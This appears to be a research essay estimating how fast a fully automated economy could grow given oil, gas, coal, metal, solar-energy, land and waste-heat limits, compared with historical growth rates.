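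Doubling the stock would take another 500 billion barrels, plus 200 to 500 billion for transport and other uses in the meantime. The world could supply that, but it would then have used roughly three-quarters or more of all recoverable oil. Wells break even at about $27 a barrel in the Middle East and $90 in the Arctic, so producers would be extracting much more of their oil from expensive deposits.

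An economy five times as large would need four more capital stocks the size of the existing one. Building them alone would take 2,000 billion barrels of oil, which is more than remains. Oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated, might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels at very high cost, just enough to make a five-fold economy conceivable but not enough to support a ten-fold one.

These conclusions depend on the estimate that a third of past oil was used to build capital. If the true share were a fifth, building the capital for an economy five times as large would take about 1,260 billion barrels, which would fit within the remaining supply if other uses stayed small. An economy ten times as large would still require more oil than remains. Industry can also make liquid fuel from coal or gas, or use electricity instead.

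The rate of oil extraction would probably become a problem before the total amount of oil did. If the first doubling took 4.3 years, as in Binder's simulation with half of output reinvested, construction would need about 116 billion barrels a year. That is over three times the world's present production of about 100 million barrels a day, and extraction costs already rise steeply above 110 million barrels a day. Either building new capital would have to take much less oil than building the old capital did, or the economy would have to switch fuels during the first doubling.

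### Gas and coal

People have used only 16% of recoverable natural gas, compared with half of recoverable oil. About 790 trillion cubic metres of gas remain. Binder estimates that building each additional copy of today's capital stock would use about 75 trillion cubic metres, including gas used for other purposes during construction. By the time the capital stock reached five times its current size, people would have used 48% of all recoverable gas, about the same share as for oil today. At ten times, they would have used 88%. He concludes that gas would run short at eight to ten times today's capital stock.

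But that assumes that oil continues to supply its present share of energy. A barrel of oil holds about as much energy as 160 cubic metres of gas, so replacing the 500 billion barrels needed for each new capital stock would take 80 trillion cubic metres. This would raise the total gas needed for each stock to 155 trillion cubic metres, and the remaining gas would support an economy only about six times today's size.

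Coal is far more plentiful. Binder estimates that over 9,600 billion tonnes are still recoverable and that each new capital stock would need 130 billion. Coal would become more expensive as miners moved from the surface to deep, thin seams. American surface mines in the Powder River Basin produce 29 tonnes per miner-hour, while underground mines in Appalachia produce 2.4. Binder expects the capital needed per tonne to rise 1.5-fold if the economy doubles and four-fold if it grows ten-fold.

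The atmosphere sets a much lower limit. Nine more capital stocks would take nearly 1,200 billion tonnes of coal. At roughly 2.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, burning it would release about as much carbon dioxide as all human activity has since 1850. Coal burned for other purposes would add to this. Binder calls burning this much coal catastrophic for the climate. The limit works only if governments or owners respect it, since factories could keep running while the climate got worse.

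### How costlier mining slows growth

Binder tests how much this matters by raising the capital needs of each kind of mining and recalculating the maximum growth rate. The baseline is 0.79 a year, for emergency operation with robot and computing costs.

| Mining that needs more capital | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
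| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Other minerals, such as stone | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| All mining together | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Doubling time for all mining together | 12 months | 17 months | 2.2 years | 4.2 years |

Oil and gas account for most of the decline because they use far more capital than any other kind of mining. Doubling the capital needed for oil and gas slows growth more than a twenty-fold increase for copper, nickel, lead and zinc. With the increases Binder considers realistic for metals, the annual growth rate falls by only about 0.02, which lengthens the doubling time by little more than a week.

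This calculation changes only the capital that mines own. Poorer ore also takes more fuel and explosives every year, which would slow growth a little further. But assuming a fixed mix of materials exaggerates the slowdown, because manufacturers would use less of whatever became expensive. The table also can't represent a resource that runs out, as he expects oil to do in an economy five times as large. Growth would then depend on solar or nuclear power rather than on the cost of deeper wells.

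### Predictions of shortage and the record so far

Many researchers expect shortages even without an industrial explosion. According to *The economic potential of metalliferous sub-volcanic brines*, copper demand in a world powered by wind, sun and tides would rise more than five-fold and exceed known reserves well before 2100. The grade of mined copper ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and Northey and colleagues found in 2014 that mined grades were close to the average grade of the remaining resources. Calvo and colleagues reported in 2016 that grades in Chile had fallen by a quarter in ten years while the mines' total energy use had risen by 46%, though part of that rise may reflect higher output.

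The opposing case starts from the fact that reserves grow. The International Copper Association points out that since 1950 the world has had, on average, about 40 years' worth of copper reserves. It put reserves at 870 million tonnes in 2020, and they are now 980 million, although miners extracted about 130 million in between. Companies have little reason to prove deposits they won't mine for decades, so reserves reflect current business plans more than what the Earth contains.

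Philibert and Arndt argue that better technology has let miners work poorer ore without using much more energy, and they expect this to continue. In most forecasts they cite, yearly copper consumption doubles by 2050. If mine production doubled over 25 years, miners would extract about 830 million tonnes, roughly what Binder allows for the first doubling of the capital stock. Philibert and Arndt expect only a small fall in ore grade and probably no rise in energy per tonne. Binder, who holds technology fixed, expects 40% more capital per tonne. They therefore disagree little about the first doubling, and Philibert and Arndt's evidence doesn't cover the third doubling.

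Prices have mostly moved as the optimists predicted. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals, including copper and nickel, would be cheaper ten years later after inflation, and he won. But metal prices swing so much that he could have lost the same bet over a different decade. Recent copper prices are also a poor guide to how much copper is left. The average US price reached a record in 2025, which Flanagan attributes mainly to uncertainty over tariffs. Pati reports in *Global copper market surplus widens to 380,000 tn in 2025* that copper averaged over $13,000 a tonne in London in January 2026, even though the world had produced more copper than it used in 2025.

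Skinner also objected that the record comes from two centuries in which technology never had to deal with a real global shortage of any material. This objection is weak against one more doubling of the economy, because known reserves are enough for that. It is stronger against an economy ten times as large, which would need more copper than geologists have located.

Recycling would meet a smaller share of demand in a fast-growing economy than it does now. It supplies a third of the copper used each year, according to Philibert and Arndt, and could supply more. The International Copper Association estimates that 13.7 million tonnes left use in 2020, of which recyclers collected 5.9 million. McKinsey's *Chasing the lost copper* projects that discarded products will supply 8.9 million tonnes a year by 2035. But scrap comes from products made years earlier. If equipment lasts ten years and the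 economy grows at 0.59 a year, the equipment wearing out today was made when the economy was 365 times smaller. Even perfect recycling would then meet less than 1% of the demand for metal, and it would become important only once growth slowed.

Philibert and Arndt think the real dangers are that mining won't expand fast enough and that refining is concentrated in a few countries. China refines nearly half the world's copper, by Flanagan's figures. Full automation would make the danger of slow mine expansion much greater. Expanding a stock of 530 million tonnes of copper at a rate of 59% a year takes about 310 million tonnes of new copper a year, nearly 14 times what mines now produce. Even if an economy of factories needed only half as much copper for its size, it would still take seven times today's production.

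Lithium gives some idea of how fast mining has expanded. According to the USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026), world production rose from 6,100 tonnes in 1994, not counting the US, to 290,000 in 2025, or about 13% a year. At that rate, copper mining would need about 15 years to grow seven-fold. Battery demand determined how fast lithium production grew, so miners with robots and unlimited orders could presumably expand faster. But a large mine usually takes several years to build, after years of exploration and permits, while Binder's main estimate assumes that construction of any kind takes about a year.

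## Energy, land and heat

A power supply with an energy payback time of T years can't grow faster than 1/T a year, even if all its energy goes into expanding it. Everything else the economy makes also takes energy, so output can grow faster than the power supply only until machines reach the physical limits of their efficiency. In practice growth stays below 1/T, because some of the energy has to go to making other things, such as steel and robots.

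The same reasoning applies to any industry that uses its own product. Steel mills contain steel, for example, and machine tools are made with other machine tools. Binder calculates such payback times from the US production tables, assuming emergency operation, robots and computing instead of workers, and no offices or other things for people. In the right-hand column, electricity replaces fossil fuels throughout the economy and all of it comes from today's utility-scale solar panels.

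| Industry | Payback time with fossil fuels | Payback time with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

Fossil power plants have short payback times because the calculation counts only the effort of extracting the fuel, not the energy in it. The longest payback time in that column, 41 days, would allow growth of 9 a year, eight times the rate of the whole economy, so no single industry is the bottleneck in the fossil economy. With solar panels, the power sector alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the whole economy grows at three-quarters of that rate.

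Replacing fossil fuels lengthens the doubling time in this calculation from 7 months to 17, not counting construction delays. Binder's central estimate of 1 to 2 a year, with methods chosen for cheap labour, therefore applies to an economy that still burns fossil fuels.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* makes a similar comparison for the production methods of 2017, using projected 2030 costs for solar and nuclear power:

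| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with five times the capital for oil and gas | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear power | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

These rates also leave out construction lags and consumption. An average lag of three and a half months, about what Binder assumes for equipment and buildings together, lowers the solar rate from 0.45 to 0.40 in the one-good formula. Including consumption with his formula lowers it further to 0.20, a doubling time of three and a half years.

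Nuclear power's small lead would probably disappear if construction time were counted, because reactors take years to build. The solar rate may also be too high, because the calculation assumes that factories run around the clock, and four hours of storage won't power a factory through the night.

### What other studies say about solar panels

Engineers have measured the payback time of solar panels independently, by adding up the energy used in each step of manufacturing. The Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, a German research body, did this for a rooftop system with Chinese-made silicon panels. According to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021), the system's payback time is 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada. These payback times would limit growth to 2.3 a year in India and 0.70 a year in Canada, so building in sunny places would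 allow faster growth.

Both figures are shorter than Binder's 1.6 years, partly because the methods differ. Life-cycle studies usually credit a panel with the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which contains two or three times as much energy as the electricity. Suppose making a panel takes three units of fuel, and the panel delivers one unit of electricity a year. If a power station needs three units of fuel to make that electricity, the panel recovers the energy used to make it in one year by this method. But if factories had to replace each unit of fuel with a unit of electricity, it would take three years. Binder counts the electricity delivered, which is the right measure for an economy without fossil fuels, and includes electricity used indirectly throughout the supply chain.

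The manufacturing data are also incomplete. pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026) describes a new dataset for a more recent type of silicon panel. The dataset covers factories with about 29% of the world's capacity for purified silicon, but only 7% of its capacity for solar cells. Better data may well change the payback time by tens of per cent, but they are unlikely to cut it from a year to a week, which would require a different kind of panel.

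### A solar panel that lasts one year

Engineers could shorten the payback time by using less energy per kilogram of material or fewer kilograms per watt. The first option has limited potential for the main metals, because chemistry sets a minimum for the energy needed to separate a metal from its ore, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Binder therefore concentrates on making everything lighter.

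Most of a silicon panel's mass is there to protect it outdoors for 25 years. That durability has little use in a fast-growing economy, so Binder designs every part to last one year. His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over soil, which robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Inside it are two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very well, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film weighs 100 grams per square metre, about a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel, and takes 4.1 megajoules per square metre to make.

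A sunny place receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The film converts a quarter of that under test conditions, but dust, heat and wiring losses reduce its output to 40 watts, or 40 joules a second. Making the film alone takes 4.1 million joules, which it would generate in about 28 hours.

The rest of the system takes longer. To supply power at night, Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron when they charge and rust the iron when they discharge. They return about 55% of the energy, compared with 85% to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, but they need roughly a tenth as much manufactured material because iron ore requires hardly any processing. Aluminium cables on steel towers carry the power to the factories.

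| Distance from panels to factories | Payback without storage | Payback with storage | With storage, at the chemical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days | 2.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12 days | 10 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days | 9.9 days |

With a 1,000 km transmission line, adding batteries shortens the payback time. Without storage, the line has to carry a whole day's energy during daylight, which takes about 2.5 times as much conductor as a steady current. Even with storage, the electrical equipment accounts for nearly two-thirds of the energy that goes into the system. The simplest improvement would be to put the factories next to the panels, though the mines have to stay near the ore.

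The last column shows the energy payback time if every material took only the minimum energy that chemistry allows, which no real factory achieves. Even then, the payback time for the system at 1,000 km would fall only to a third.

### The energy that goes into factories

An energy payback time of ten days could double the power supply in a week if the factories that make the film, cables and batteries took no energy to build. But building them does take energy, and as with the cost of robot factories, fast growth leaves little time to spread it over their output. If the economy doubles every two weeks, the average smelter is only about three weeks old.

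Binder estimates this cost for 36 manufacturing processes. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules (trillion joules) to build. In a year it produces about 810 tonnes of aluminium, which take 62 terajoules to make, so the cell needs 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it. When he adds up all the processes for the system with storage at 1,000 km, the payback time in days becomes

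T = 10.4 + 154 × g

where g is the growth rate per day. Faster growth makes the average factory younger and so raises the energy cost of everything it produces. Setting g equal to 1/T gives

154 × g² + 10.4 × g = 1

which has the solution g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days.

Factories also take time to build. Binder allows two to three weeks for most plants and up to five for those with very hot furnaces. Materials take time to process, and refining copper takes a week. Solar panels, once built, generate power only in daylight.

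| Included in the calculation | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to build the power system | 7 days |
| The same, plus energy to build the factories | 13 days |
| The same, plus time for processing and construction | 16 days |
| Energy only, but with factories as capital-intensive as today's | 32 days |

He then adds a delay for transport and waiting at each link in the supply chain. Even with twelve days per link, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month for systems with or without storage, at 0 or 1,000 km. The 32-day result is useful because it doesn't depend on his lighter factories, but it still depends on his panels and batteries and doesn't include delays.

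### What the design has yet to prove

No manufacturer produces this film at scale. The best cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and Binder expects finished panels to reach 22% to 25%, so his 25% is at the top of his range. The closest product with factory data combines perovskite with ordinary silicon. PV Tech's *Lifecycle study of perovskites finds lower environmental impact than silicon modules* reports on an assessment of such panels from a production line in Germany. The lower impact is encouraging for perovskite, but Binder's design omits the silicon cell to save energy and material.

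The film also has to survive a year of rain, wind and sunlight under very thin moisture barriers. If it failed after six months, the economy could still grow quickly, because the film would already have produced many times what it took to make. The batteries are less certain, because the design needs one of their catalysts to last a year and it has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. A simpler catalyst would lower the batteries' efficiency slightly, from 55% to about 50%.

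The factory estimates have weaker support than the panel's list of materials. Claude sized the plants and estimated their construction times. Real aluminium smelters and chip plants take years to build, and nobody has built one in a few weeks.

Materials could also run short early. Based on the quantities Binder lists, supplying about 60 terawatts would use up the known reserves of caesium, and supplying about 70 would use up the known reserves of iodine. Both figures are less than four times today's 18 terawatts. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks a panel without caesium should be possible.

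The calculation covers only the energy system and the factories that build it, which is a much larger gap. Binder acknowledges that robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains and might limit growth more. Making a chip takes three months, long enough for more than five doublings at 16 days each.

His production tables imply that even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate in the fossil economy would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. The light solar system would therefore be useful because it could remove most of the penalty for giving up fossil fuels. Doubling the whole economy within weeks would require similar improvements in almost every other industry.

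### Running out of land

Binder's film produces 40 watts per square metre, so supplying today's 18 terawatts would take 450,000 square kilometres, about the area of Sweden. Covering all 149 million square kilometres of land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is 333 times today's energy use, or 8.4 doublings. At the solar growth rate of 0.45 a year, the economy would reach that level in 13 years.

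People would object long before then, since the area includes every farm, forest and city. The figure is also too high because it is based on desert sunlight everywhere, even in Greenland and Antarctica. Covering the Sahara, about 9.2 million square kilometres, would supply roughly 370 terawatts and allow 4.4 doublings. But most of today's 18 terawatts comes from fuel, and engines and power stations lose much of that energy as heat. Electricity does more work per unit of energy, so it might allow about one extra doubling.

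*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a much higher limit, estimating that solar power on Earth could raise the energy people capture about 3,000-fold, or 11.6 doublings, to 54,000 terawatts. Binder's film would supply only about 20,000 terawatts even if it covered the oceans as well as the land. If the 54,000 terawatts are electricity, reaching that figure would therefore require far better panels over the whole planet. But a nine-fold difference in the limit is only about three doublings, or five years of growth at 0.45 a year.

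### How much heat the Earth can lose

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 commentary in *Nature Physics*, adds this heat to the planet's energy balance:

absorbed sunlight + heat from human activity = surface area × σ × T⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius above absolute zero), and σ is a physical constant. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, 1% more heat raises the temperature by about 0.25%. The equation gives 255 kelvins without greenhouse gases, and Murphy adds a constant 33 degrees for their effect.

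The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Energy use equal to one per cent of that, about 1,200 terawatts, is six doublings from today's level and would raise the temperature by about 0.6 °C. Each further doubling would roughly double the warming.

| Doublings of today's energy use | Heat released (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
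| 0 | 18 | 0.015% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,150 | 0.9% | 0.6 °C |
| 7 | 2,300 | 1.9% | 1.2 °C |
| 8 | 4,600 | 3.8% | 2.4 °C |
| 9 | 9,200 | 7.5% | 4.7 °C |
| 10 | 18,400 | 15% | 9 °C |

The table assumes that all the heat is new to the climate, as heat from fossil and nuclear fuel is. It also leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, 1,200 terawatts comes to 2.4 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, cite an estimate of 2.7 watts per square metre for the effect of the greenhouse gases that people have added so far. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, which climate scientists usually expect to cause roughly 3 °C of warming in the long run. At that ratio, 1,200 terawatts would eventually warm the planet by nearly 2 °C, three times the figure in the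 table.

Balbi and Lingam tested a similar equation against climate simulations for the continental US and western Europe. The equation gave 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The test is limited because winds carry heat in and out of a region, but it suggests that the simple equation underestimates warming.

Waste heat is negligible at present. Murphy puts it at 0.1 watts per square metre and compares it with the roughly 1 watt per square metre by which the Earth now absorbs more energy than it loses. This overstates waste heat fourfold, because his figure is for the Earth's cross-section, which is a quarter of its surface area. Balbi and Lingam's figure of 0.04 is the right one to use because it is averaged over the whole surface. In projections that start from Murphy's figure, the correction delays any given amount of warming by two doublings. The table above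 isn't affected because it starts from terawatts.

### Why solar power adds less heat

Nuclear reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms. Curtis and Lugauer (2025) report in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* that a typical coal plant gives off two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity, and that nuclear plants do no better. The electricity also turns into heat when people use it, so each unit of electricity adds three units of heat in total. A fusion plant that boiled water to drive turbines would probably be similar.

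Solar panels use sunlight that would reach the Earth anyway, but they are darker than most ground, so installing them usually makes the Earth absorb more of that sunlight. Zhu and Zhu (2026) overlook this in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* when they conclude that solar power is thermodynamically safe because it only redirects existing heat.

If the ground reflects 25% of sunlight and a solar panel reflects 5%, then for every 100 watts of sunlight, the panel absorbs 95 watts where the ground would have absorbed 75. The planet gains 20 watts of heat. If the panel turns 20 watts of the sunlight into electricity, it adds one watt of heat per watt of electricity, a third of what a nuclear plant adds. On pale desert sand that reflects 40%, the panel adds 35 watts of heat for the same 20 watts of electricity, while over dark ocean it adds almost nothing.

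Balbi and Lingam's formula gives a lower figure than this for the extra heat from solar power, because it counts all the light a panel absorbs as usable power, while real panels convert only about a fifth to a quarter of it. If the planet reflects 30% of sunlight and the panels reflect none, the formula gives 0.3 watts of extra heat per watt of power.

On these rough figures, generating 6,000 terawatts of solar electricity from all the land would add the same amount of heat and warm the planet by about 3 °C before feedbacks. Generating that electricity in nuclear plants would add 18,000 terawatts of heat and warm the planet by about 9 °C. Heat would become a serious problem before either land or nuclear fuel ran out.

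People could release more heat without warming the planet further by reflecting more sunlight. To offset 1,200 terawatts, they would have to whiten about 12 million square kilometres of sunny ground, an area larger than Europe, so that it reflected 75% of sunlight instead of 25%. This would be a huge project today but a minor one for an economy 64 times as large. It would also compete with solar panels for the sunniest land.

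Machines can work in temperatures that would kill crops and people, so heat, like carbon dioxide, would limit growth early only if somebody enforced the limit.

### Predictions of when heat will stop growth

Murphy assumes that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century, which is close to its past average. Energy use would then exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in just over 400 years, and waste heat would bring the surface to the boiling point of water at about the same time. He uses this calculation to show that extending past growth indefinitely is absurd, not to predict what will happen. His equation treats all energy used as new heat, whatever its source.

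*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) also uses the boiling point as its limit and puts it 67 years away. The estimate assumes that the world's entire energy use grows 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use. But by the paper's own figures, AI accounted for only 1.5% of electricity in 2024. At 15% a year, AI's electricity use would take about 40 years to match all the energy the world uses now, which moves the boiling point to more than a century away.

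If machines could do all the work, the whole economy might grow even faster than 15% a year, and that objection would no longer apply. The choice of limit matters more. Boiling is 14 doublings away in Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation, while serious warming is about six away. At a growth rate of 0.45 a year, 14 doublings take 22 years and six take nine. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 100 °C.

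Even a very large fuel supply would not sustain rapid growth in energy use for long. They calculate that the oceans' deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel, contains 15.8 trillion exajoules of energy. That would last 25 billion years at the present rate of use, 633 exajoules a year. If energy use grew by 0.45 a year, the deuterium would last about 51 years, but the heat would become dangerous after nine.

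Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, estimate that the Earth will warm by another 0.3 °C, to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, in six and a half years. They divide the heat needed for this warming by the heat the Earth now accumulates each year. They call that accumulation waste heat, but nearly all of it comes from greenhouse gases. Human energy use is about 3% as large and would take some 250 years to supply the heat needed for this warming, even if none of it escaped into space. Their figure is therefore a rough estimate of greenhouse warming and shows almost nothing about how much energy an automated economy could use.

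### Growth without more energy

Once heat stopped energy use from growing, output could still rise if each unit of output took less energy. Curtis and Lugauer add waste heat to a standard growth model and find that long-run growth cannot exceed the rate at which the heat released per unit of output falls. If that rate is 0.4% a year, about the historical pace in their data, damage from heat lowers output per person by 19% in 2200 and 91% in 2400. If the rate is higher than the growth rate of technology, there is no damage. Curtis and Lugauer hold saving constant and warn that their model economy may be unrealistically unstable, since people would presumably invest more in efficiency as the damage grew.

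In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) try to reconcile physicists, who stress finite resources, with economists, who stress substitution and productivity. They find that waste heat limits growth in a few hundred years or never, depending on which plausible assumptions are used. The "never" result is for modest growth in an economy with human workers. An economy that doubled every year and a half would have to halve its energy use per unit of output just as often to keep its total energy use constant.

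If the energy supply stopped growing, efficiency gains could not keep raising the output of physical goods for long. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient, and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. Chemistry also sets a minimum for the energy needed to make steel and aluminium. Efficiency might therefore double physical output once or twice. Services that need little energy could grow for longer, but Murphy doubts that they could keep GDP growing forever. For that to happen, the price of food, energy and materials would have to shrink to almost nothing compared with people's incomes, even though the supply of these goods had stopped growing.

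### Leaving the Earth

The Sun emits about 2 billion times as much power as reaches the Earth. Capturing all of it would take a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, known as a Dyson swarm after the physicist Freeman Dyson. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, today's energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's whole output. That would take 1,300 years at Murphy's growth rate of 2.3% a year, but only 68 years at a rate of 0.45 a year.

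Collectors in space get several times as much sunlight as panels on the ground and need no batteries for the night. Their heat radiates into space without warming the Earth, but radiation is the only way to shed it because there is no air or water to carry it away. Zhu and Zhu expect that large computing centres in orbit would need radiators covering several square kilometres.

Distance would slow growth, since materials might take years to travel between planets. If that added an average lag of two years, the formula for construction lags would lower growth from 0.45 to about 0.27 a year. The last 36 doublings, from covering the Earth's land to capturing the Sun's whole output, would then take 94 years instead of 55. No one has built any part of such an industry, so these figures only illustrate how the delay would affect growth.

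Once an economy uses all of the Sun's output, any further energy has to come from other stars, which it can't reach faster than light. After t years of expansion, it can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. If stars are evenly spread, the energy available in that sphere grows with its volume, in proportion to t³. The growth rate of t³ is 3/t, so this maximum energy supply grows by 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a thousand years. Energy use therefore can't grow at a constant rate forever, however low the rate.

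Faster growth reaches the speed-of-light limit sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how far an economy could spread before its edge would have to move at the speed of light to sustain its growth. At 15% a year, that distance is 20 light-years. At 45% a year, it is less than 7 light-years, which includes only a handful of stars besides the Sun. Their combined light would allow less than two more doublings, so exponential growth at that rate would effectively end once the economy used all of the Sun's output.

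At Murphy's 2.3% a year, energy use would go from the output of the Sun to that of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way in 1,100 years, but light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The galaxy is a fairly flat disc, so once the expansion had spanned the disc's thickness, the number of stars within reach would grow only with the square of time. After 10,000 years, doubling that number would take at least another 4,000 years.

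## How the projected rates compare with past industrialisation

No large economy is known to have doubled its output within a year, though a few small oil producers have, including Equatorial Guinea in 1997, according to World Bank figures. In the fastest long peacetime expansions of large economies, which took place in Japan, South Korea and China, output doubled about every seven years. The table compares these expansions with the main results for a fully automated economy.

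| Economy and period | Growth over one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World population, 10,000 BC to year 1 | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
| World population, year 1 to 1500 | 0.06% | 1,100 years |
| World population, 1500 to 1750 | 0.2% | 330 years |
| Britain, 1760 to 1831 | 1.4% | 50 years |
| United States since 1870 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| Japan, 1960s | 10% | 7 years |
| South Korea outside farming, 1966 to 1990 | 10.3% | 7 years |
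| China, 2002 to 2011 | 10.7% | 7 years |
| United States at war, 1939 to 1944 | 14% | 5 years |
| Automated, solar power, with consumption and construction lags | 22% | 3.5 years |
| Automated, fossil fuels, with consumption | 38% | 2.2 years |
| Automated, fossil fuels, all output reinvested | 80% | 1.2 years |
| The same, with plants running 168 hours a week | 159% | 9 months |
| Automated, methods chosen for cheap labour, all output reinvested | 170% to 640% | 4 to 8 months |

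The first three rows show population growth because output per person changed little before industrialisation and nobody measured it. These rates are calculated from the population estimates in De Long (1998), which are 4 million for 10,000 BC, 170 million for year 1, 425 million for 1500 and 720 million for 1750. The British figure is an average of Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley's 1992 estimates, which rise from about 0.6% a year in the 1760s and 1770s to 1.9% after 1800. The long American series is Angus Maddison's, the South Korean rate comes from Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), and the Chinese rate is the official one.

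The American war economy grew faster than any of the peacetime cases, but it started with millions of unemployed workers and many idle factories. Much of its output was weapons, which are hard to value because no ordinary market set their prices.

China's economy grew at a continuously compounded rate of 0.10 a year, the fastest peacetime growth on record for a large economy. The projected rate in the main automated case is 0.59, about six times as high.

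### What limited growth before coal

The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), calls pre-industrial economies "organic", because nearly everything they used came from plants or from animals that ate plants. Land supplied food, wool, leather and timber. It also supplied heat, through firewood, and most mechanical work, through the food that horses and labourers ate. Producing more of one of these meant taking land from another.

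Land tightly limited iron production when the fuel was charcoal. Wrigley estimates that making 10,000 tons of iron this way required felling about 100,000 acres of woodland. Such an economy could make enough iron for nails and ploughshares, but not for railways. England and the Netherlands improved their farming and trade for centuries, but the fixed area of land limited each improvement. In growth models with a scarce input, this corresponds to a large exponent v on the resource.

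Coal removed that limit by replacing a yearly flow with a stock that had built up over millions of years. Wrigley calculates that supplying the same heat from wood would have required woodland covering about a third of England and Wales in 1800, and about one and a half times their total area by 1850. Steam engines then turned the heat into motion, so coal could replace muscles as well as firewood.

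Coal-powered industry still needed workers. Men cut coal by hand, and British mines employed over a million of them by 1913. Spinning machines needed people to mend broken threads, and locomotives needed drivers and firemen. England's population grew by about 1% a year between 1760 and 1831, so most of the 1.4% annual growth in British output only kept pace with population. Output per person grew faster once better machines had spread through more of the economy.

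Full automation would remove the limit set by labour, which coal left in place. An economy that then gave up fossil fuels would again depend on land for energy, but land would limit it far less than before. Woodland producing two tons of dry wood per acre a year yields roughly 0.3 watts of heat per square metre. Binder's solar film would yield 40 watts of electricity from the same area, over a hundred times as much.

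### Whether growth has been speeding up all along

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a feedback loop that could have made growth accelerate long before industrialisation. A larger population has more potential inventors, and any number of people can use an idea at once, so technology improves faster for everyone. When food limits population, better technology lets more people survive. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

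Kremer tested whether larger populations lead to faster technological change by comparing societies that had no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the much larger population of Eurasia and Africa. He found that societies that started with larger populations went on to have faster technological change and population growth.

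We can roughly check the rule against De Long's population figures. The last column below shows what growth would have been if it were proportional to population, with the proportion set to match the years from 1750 to 1850.

| Period | Actual population growth per year | Growth under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1000 BC | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 1000 BC to year 1 | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| Year 1 to 1000 | 0.04% | 0.12% |
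| 1000 to 1500 | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| 1500 to 1750 | 0.21% | 0.30% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 0.51% | 0.51% |
| 1850 to 1900 | 0.81% | 0.80% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 0.66% | 1.16% |
| 1950 to 1998 | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The rule works fairly well from 1500 to 1900. Before 1500 it is wrong by a factor of two or three, and after year 1 growth fell by two-thirds when, under the rule, it should have doubled. The rule has failed again since the 1960s. Under it, today's population of eight billion would grow by over 4% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%.

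Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth stopped accelerating because birth rates fell. Until about 1880, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which led to more output. Then people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the loop. American output per person has grown steadily by about 2% a year ever since. Davidson attributes this to a rise in the number of researchers, offset by new ideas becoming harder to find.

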